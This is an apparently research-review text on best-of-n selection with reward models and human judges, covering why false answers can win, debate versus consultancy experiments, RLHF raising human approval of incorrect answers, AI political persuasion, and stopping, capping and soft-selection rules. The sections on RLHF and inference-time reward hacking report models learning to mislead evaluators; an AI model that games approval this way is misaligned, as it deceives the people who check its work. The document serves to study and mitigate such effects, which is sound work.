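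An answer's average score varies more when it has fewer ratings, just as a school's average varies more when it has fewer pupils. Suppose that 100 answers are equally persuasive and that raters of the same answer disagree with a standard deviation of 20. Half of the answers have four ratings each and the other half have 16, so their averages have standard deviations of 10 and 5. The highest-scored and lowest-scored answers each come from the four-rating half more than 99 percent of the time.

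False answers are more likely to win if they receive fewer ratings, for example because they are newer or a website shows them to fewer people, since an average of fewer ratings varies more. Suppose both groups have a persuasiveness variance of 64 and a disagreement variance of 336, true answers average 10 points more, and each group has 50 answers. With ten ratings per answer, the winner is true about 94 percent of the time. If each true answer instead gets 16 ratings and each false one gets four, the total is still 1,000, but the spreads are √(64 + 336/16), or 9.2, for true answers and √(64 + 336/4), or 12.2, for false ones. The winner is then true only about 70 percent of the time.

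Giving each answer the same number of ratings removes this effect. If the ratings have already been collected, one can draw an equal number at random for each answer and average only those. Neither method makes the spreads equal if raters disagree more about false answers.

### Reasons for a wider or a narrower false spread

False answers can be wrong in many ways, which may not be equally convincing. One may contradict itself in the first sentence, while another gives plausible figures and the conclusion the reader hoped for. True answers to the same question have to agree on the main point, so they have less room to differ. But absurd answers widen the spread only at the low end, as they do with the reward models' scores, and don't become the most-approved answer.

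On the other hand, raters can check answers. If they recognise nearly every false answer, false answers will score near the bottom of the scale and have a small spread. True answers may then have the wider spread, since some are explained better than others.

Partial checking can have the opposite effect. If raters can only approve or reject, and they spot the error in a false answer with probability q, the variance of their verdicts on false answers is q(1 − q). That is 0.09 when they spot 10 percent of errors, 0.25 when they spot half, and 0.02 when they spot 98 percent. As raters get better at checking, this spread grows until they spot half the errors, then shrinks.

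The risk that the most-approved answer is false also depends on whether raters miss the same errors. Suppose each rater approves 20 percent of false answers. If raters miss errors independently, with the same chance for every error, three raters all approve only 0.8 percent of false answers, and a batch with 50 false answers contains a unanimously approved one about a third of the time. If all raters approve the same 20 percent, such a batch almost always contains one. The variance of single verdicts is 0.16 in both cases, but it comes entirely from raters disagreeing about the same answer in the first case and from some answers being more persuasive than others in the second.

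### Selecting arguments for persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing true and false answers under selection. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, choosing between a correct answer and a tempting incorrect one. In "consultancy", a language model with access to the story argued for one answer, which was incorrect half the time, and the judge could question the model. In "debate", two models argued for opposite answers. To make the arguments more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated up to 32 at a time and had GPT-4-Turbo pick the one most likely to win the judge's approval.

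In consultancy, where the judge heard only one side, incorrect consultants gained more than correct ones as the number of arguments rose, and the judge's accuracy fell. Under the same kind of selection in debate, where the judge heard both sides, more persuasive models gave the correct side a larger advantage, and accuracy rose.

A wider spread among incorrect arguments would produce the consultancy result, but there are other possible explanations. Khan and colleagues suggest that language models already argue well for correct answers because of how developers train them, so selection has less to improve. Also, a consultant who argues for the correct answer and already wins most of the time can't win much more often, however widely the arguments vary.

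These comparisons used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Khan and colleagues' main test with human judges always used the best of 16 arguments, so it doesn't show how people's accuracy changes with the number of arguments. People were right 78 percent of the time in consultancy and 88 percent in debate. In a smaller experiment with two less persuasive models, people's accuracy differed less between correct and incorrect consultants than it did in the main test. That fits the idea that persuasiveness helps the incorrect side more when nobody argues back, but the two experiments also used different models and questions.

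Khan and colleagues also report that, among 21 judges, accuracy varied much more from judge to judge when the consultant was incorrect than when it was correct. Accuracy also varied more from question to question. Neither result establishes a wider false spread, because neither shows how much approval varies between false answers to one question. Part of the difference also arises because averages over a few verdicts scatter more when accuracy is lower. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time has a variance of 0.09 per verdict, and one who is right 60 percent of the time has a variance of 0.24.

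One of their measurements does compare the two sides within a question, though with an automated judge. GPT-4-Turbo rated 16 arguments for each debater, and the gap between its highest and lowest ratings was wider for the incorrect debater. Khan and colleagues think incorrect debaters have a variety of poor arguments available, which selection discards. If so, much of the extra spread lies below the mean, and the highest-rated argument can't come from there.

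Combining up to six people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent, and also raised it in consultancy. Many individual errors were therefore not shared by all judges. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the gain came from averaging out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. A majority vote over one judge's repeated verdicts, by contrast, can't correct an error that the judge makes most of the time. With GPT-4-Turbo, such a vote cut errors by 19 percent in debate but slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy.

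### When approval becomes the target

A language model can also learn to produce false answers that people approve. Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that earn high predicted approval. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For programs, they used success on two simple tests as a stand-in for approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

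Correctness barely improved, but approval of incorrect answers rose sharply. On passage questions, it rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. On programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on questions the model got wrong before and after training, so the increase didn't come from a different mix of questions.

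The judges also rated their confidence that an answer was correct on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 percent. After training, more of the incorrect answers to passage questions received full confidence. For incorrect programs, the increase was mainly at 75 percent. This is direct evidence that more false answers can receive high human approval, but it doesn't establish that they outnumber true answers at that level. The published confidence distribution covers only incorrect answers and pools many questions. The payment scheme also discouraged judges from choosing 50 percent, which could have widened the spread by itself.

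A larger panel might not help, because judges checked the programs with only a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program in a pilot study. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass every test a judge wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. If all judges try only simple inputs, they will all miss an error that appears only on complicated ones, so one judge with a thorough test suite would be more useful than many with simple tests.

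*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which about 77,000 British adults talked with language models that tried to change their opinions on political issues. Some conditions used best-of-n selection, with a reward model trained to predict opinion change picking each reply from at least 12 candidates. For two open models, selection increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models gained less from selection. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been more alike, leaving less to choose between.

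The loss of accuracy need not mean that false claims are especially persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The number of factual claims did predict persuasion. In the conditions built to persuade most, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent on average. They therefore made about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, and about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. The reward model may have favoured replies with many claims, and such replies may contain more errors.

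A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. These results seem to fit a near-zero edge for true answers better than a wider spread for false ones. If true and false claims have the same distribution of approval, selection returns false ones at the same rate as the writer produces them. However, these listeners judged whole conversations about politics, and people comparing answers to a factual question may be better at spotting false ones.

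### The missing measurement

None of these experiments reports the variance or the upper tail of human approval separately for true and false answers to the same question. The 2024 and 2025 results also come from older language models, whose false answers may have been easier or harder to recognise than those of current models.

To fill the gap, researchers would need many questions with known correct answers, many candidate answers to each question, and several ratings of every candidate on a fine scale. Disagreement among raters of the same answer gives an estimate of ω². Subtracting ω²/r from the variance of the answers' average scores then gives τ². If false answers' four-rater averages have a variance of 148 and ω² is 336, τ² is 148 − 336/4, or 64. Researchers would have to do this calculation separately for true and false answers within each question.

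With 200 questions, 50 true and 50 false answers to each, and four ratings per answer, the study would need 80,000 ratings, about twelve times the 6,476 judgments that Khan and colleagues collected. For bell-shaped scores, the relative error of a spread estimated from N answers is about 1/√(2N). That would be 10 percent for one group on a single question but below 1 percent over all 200, enough to detect even a small typical difference in spread between the groups. The upper tail is harder to measure because each question has only one top-scored answer. The study would estimate how often that answer is true from 200 cases, with a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

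How raters are assigned also matters. If one person rates all 100 answers to a question, differences in generosity between raters cancel, but the rater may work out the correct answer along the way. For this reason, Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see a question only once. With 400 raters, each could score one randomly chosen answer to every question, and the researchers could estimate each rater's generosity from the other questions and subtract it. A new group could then rate the winning answers again. Scores would fall for answers that won through lucky ratings, while false answers that people generally find convincing would keep their high scores.

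## Can the harmful number of candidates be found in advance?

A developer would like to know in advance the n at which the share of top-scoring answers that are true starts to fall. Someone who knows the score distributions of true and false answers can calculate this point from the exact formula, but in ordinary use nobody has labelled the answers. Yano and colleagues estimate the point from unlabelled scores as the answers come in, while Gui and colleagues measure it beforehand on answers they know to be true or false.

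### Stopping on unlabelled scores

The rule that Yano and colleagues propose, *tail-tension early stopping*, handles one question at a time:

1. Draw and score 32 candidates. The rule never stops earlier, because the extreme-value approximation behind it is still off by about 3 to 4 percent on average at 32.
2. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the scores. The fit gives each curve a mean, a spread and a share of the answers. Treat the curve with the higher mean as the true answers and the other as the false ones.
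3. If the lower curve is wider, calculate n*, the rough estimate of where the best false score catches up with the best true one.
4. If n* is no larger than the number of candidates already drawn, stop and return the top-scored answer so far. Otherwise draw more and repeat, up to the planned number.

The fit needs little computation, and stopping early saves the cost of writing and scoring the remaining candidates.

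The main test used RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the judge for which extra candidates did harm particularly often. On problems where extra candidates did harm, the rule was more accurate than plain best-of-n and used far fewer candidates. On problems where accuracy kept rising, stopping early couldn't improve it. The RAMO results appear only as curves, but numerical results are available for four other judges with a planned total of 8,192 candidates.

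| Judge | Harmed problems, no stopping | Harmed problems, with the rule | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with the rule | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% |
| RB2 | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% |

The rule reduces the number of candidates used, but it prevents only part of the harm. Accuracy on the harmed problems falls by 8 to 13 percentage points between their best number of candidates and 8,192, and the rule recovers only 26 to 44 percent of that loss. With smaller planned totals, it sometimes stops when it shouldn't, which lowers overall accuracy by up to 0.4 points.

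Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five variants of an earlier stopping rule by Kalayci and colleagues. At an average of 1,024 candidates, Yano's rule was right 33.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.5 to 32.2 percent for the variants that could use that many candidates. At an average of 32 candidates, the methods were about equally accurate.

Part of the weakness comes from n* itself. In the earlier case with an edge of 1, n* was about a hundred times the best number of candidates, so the rule would stop far too late even with a perfect fit. The fit also adds error. If the means are only half a spread apart, the two curves merge into a single hump, and 32 scores give very little information about which curves produced it. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on scores that don't form two clear humps or are far from bell-shaped.

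### When the higher-scoring group is false

The second step can also mislabel the groups. If false answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, the rule labels them as true. Because the group with the lower mean is narrower, the rule never stops and gives the same result as plain best-of-n. More candidates do harm in this case, so the rule fails to prevent that harm but doesn't add to it.

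The harmful mistake occurs when false answers have the higher mean and true answers the wider spread. The true share then falls at first and recovers as n grows, and the rule may stop before the recovery. Only 1.4 percent of the problem instances were of this kind. As a precaution, Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the two means are at least one point apart. This reduces the figure to 0.4 percent, but it also reduces the share of instances where stopping could help from 71 to 57 percent. But these percentages come from the labelled groups, so they don't include cases where the fitted curves fail to match the true and false answers at all.

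Judges also score on different scales, so a developer would have to set the threshold separately for each one. On one language model's answers to MATH problems, one point is slightly more than one standard deviation of the true answers' scores under RB2, but only about a seventh of a standard deviation under Skywork's Llama-8B judge.

A more basic difficulty is that we can't tell from unlabelled scores which group is true. Suppose half the scores come from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and spread 1, and half from one with mean 0 and spread 1.25. With a million candidates, the true share at the top is 4 percent if the first curve belongs to the true answers and 96 percent if it belongs to the false ones. The unlabelled scores have the same distribution in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two.

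Gui and colleagues also argue, more generally, that the combined distribution of scores doesn't determine the tail odds. The stopping rule therefore assumes that the group with the higher mean score consists of the true candidates. That assumption held in 89 percent of the problem instances, which explains how the rule can help on average. But someone using the rule on a new task can't check the assumption without labels.

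### Testing a cap on labelled answers

The alternative is to label some answers first. Gui and colleagues tested this on their 65 combinations of task and judge, with 32 candidates per question. They split each combination's questions into halves, balanced by which language model wrote the answers. On the first half, they calculated the *tail excess*, their earlier measure of the excess of true answers in the top four. If it was zero or positive, they kept n at 32. If it was negative, they capped n at whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 gave the highest accuracy on that half.

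They then measured the cap's effect on the second half, swapped the halves, and repeated the procedure. Testing on separate questions matters because the cap that works best on one set does so partly by luck.

The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations compared with always using 32 candidates (95 percent interval from 0.19 to 1.68). On the six combinations with negative tail excess, the average gain was 9.2 points (interval from 5.2 to 13.8). Averaged over all 65 combinations, those six gains come to 0.85 points, so they account for essentially the whole improvement.

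For five of the six judges, the cap recovered everything lost by using 32 candidates instead of the best number. But for four of them the best number was one, which amounts to not using the judge for selection at all.

The *AUC* is the usual measure of how well the tail excess predicted where a cap would help. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where a cap helped had a worse warning value than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

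| Warning sign | Needs truth labels | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Low pairwise accuracy | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Spread of the high scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

The difference between the first two is too small to distinguish from chance, so ordinary pairwise accuracy would have worked about as well on these data. The tail excess should do better when a judge fails only on its highest scores, but most of the judges that failed here also failed on ordinary pairs. A cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 halves.

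The third row is consistent with the argument that score shape alone isn't enough, but it doesn't test the stopping rule, because a single measure of spread involves neither two fitted curves nor an assumption about which one is true. Neither preprint tests the other's method, and the methods cover different ranges of n. The audit ends at 32 candidates, so it misses the declines in larger batches. The stopping rule only starts at 32, which is too late to catch the failures on programming problems.

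Gui and colleagues also suggest using labelled answers to stop at the first n where one more candidate no longer raises the estimated true share. This finds the best n only if Q, the share of true answers at each rank, has a single peak. Suppose Q is 40 percent in the lower half of the ranks, 80 percent from there to the 99th percentile, 20 percent from there to the 99.99th, and 80 percent above that. The true share at the top is then 76 percent with six candidates, 23 percent with 500 and about 80 percent with 50,000. The rule would stop at six, which is still sensible for anyone who can't generate tens of thousands of candidates.

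### No finite pool certifies a larger number

A labelled pool of K answers per question can't show that it is safe to select from more than K candidates, because a defect in the top fraction d of the ranks has little effect until the number of candidates, n, is near 1/d.

For example, suppose that 80 percent of a judge's high-scoring answers are true, except in the top thousandth, where only 20 percent are. With 32 candidates, the winner comes from the top thousandth about 3 percent of the time, which lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. In a test with 500 questions, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, so nobody would notice the drop. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy falls by 38 points, and with 8,192 it falls by 60.

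Adding questions helps only up to a point. A hundred times as many would reduce the standard error to about 0.18 points, enough to reveal this defect. But if the defect affected only the top hundred-thousandth, it would lower accuracy at 32 candidates by about 0.02 points, too little for even 50,000 questions to reveal. Gui and colleagues proved this limit for finite pools, and adding more questions can't remove it.

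More candidates per question are a better use of the effort. Testing n = 8,192 candidates per question on 500 questions would require about 4.1 million scored and labelled answers. That is feasible when a program can check the final number in a mathematics problem, but not when a person has to check each answer.

A theoretical assumption about the tail could fill the gap if it could be verified. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of false answers that score above each level. If errors are independent of truth, the slope at high scores shows whether the share of selected answers that are true will keep rising, level off or return to the base rate. But a plot based on 1,000 false answers ends near the score that one in 1,000 exceeds. A rare kind of misreading could still change the slope beyond that point, and neither the plot nor the pool would show it. A cap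 also applies only to the mix of tasks and writers that produced the pool, since the same judge performed well on one model's programs and poorly on another's.

### Softer selection rules

A developer can weaken the preference for the highest score instead of limiting n. In *soft best-of-n*, a candidate with score s is chosen with probability proportional to exp(λs). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that sets λ or n to the value that gives the best true results on a sample of answers. The paper also introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which sets the number of candidates to one plus a random Poisson variable, so a developer only has to tune that variable's average.

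The case for tuning depends on a theorem that the true result has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated too generally. It is meant to cover any bounded measure of truth, but the four-band judge above has two turning points. A search that stops at the first peak could therefore miss a better setting.

Soft selection prevents a collapse, but it doesn't always beat ordinary selection with a small n. In the worked case, true answers have an edge of 0.5, the spreads are 1 for true answers and 1.25 for false ones, and there are equal numbers of each. With very many candidates, soft selection multiplies the odds of a true answer by exp(0.5λ − 0.281λ²). The best λ is about 0.89, which gives a true share of 56 percent, while the share under ordinary selection approaches zero. Ordinary selection from only five candidates gives 58 percent and takes much less computation.

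On real data, Gui and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches. A soft rule based on ranks gained 0.68 points over all 65 combinations and 9.16 on the six at risk, while the cap gained 0.85 and 9.24.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a "pessimistic" rule. It accepts or rejects candidates at random in a way that penalizes making any answer much more likely than the language model makes it. They prove that once the number of candidates passes a point set by the strength of the penalty, adding more does no harm. In their test on GSM8K, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, but it showed no such decline under the pessimistic rule.

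Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed in 2026, chooses between these attitudes automatically. According to Gui and colleagues, it estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. Yano and colleagues object that a heavy tail can come from true answers, in which case caution reduces accuracy. Here too, it is hard to tell from unlabelled scores which answers are true.

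Majority of the Bests, by Rakhsha and colleagues, takes many small batches from the pool, finds the top-scored answer in each, and returns the final answer that wins most often. If the right answer wins 40 percent of batches and three wrong answers win 20 percent each, a single batch usually picks a wrong answer, but the most frequent winner is right. The method fails if one wrong answer wins more batches than the right one.

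| Rule | What it needs besides the judge's scores |
|---|---|
| HedgeTune | Truth labels for a sample of answers |
| Pessimistic selection | A penalty strength and, according to Gui and colleagues, the language model's probability for each answer |
| Best-of-Tails | Scores rescaled to a known upper limit |
| Majority of the Bests | Final answers that a program can match with each other, and a batch size |

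The last requirement rules out direct use on programming problems, because two correct programs rarely look the same. Gui and colleagues could not compare their caps with pessimistic selection and Best-of-Tails because the probabilities and upper limits were missing.

None of these rules can fully compensate for a poor judge. Huang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every selection rule. Let ε² be the judge's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Let C measure how far an ideal selector must shift towards answers that the model rarely gives. If the ideal selector returns only true answers and the model is right with probability p, C is 1/p. For C of at least 16, there are cases in which any rule falls short of the ideal by at least

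¼ · √(C · ε²).

If one answer in 25 is true and the judge's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in such a case is at least 12.5 percentage points. Halving the judge's error halves this minimum, but drawing more candidates does not change it.
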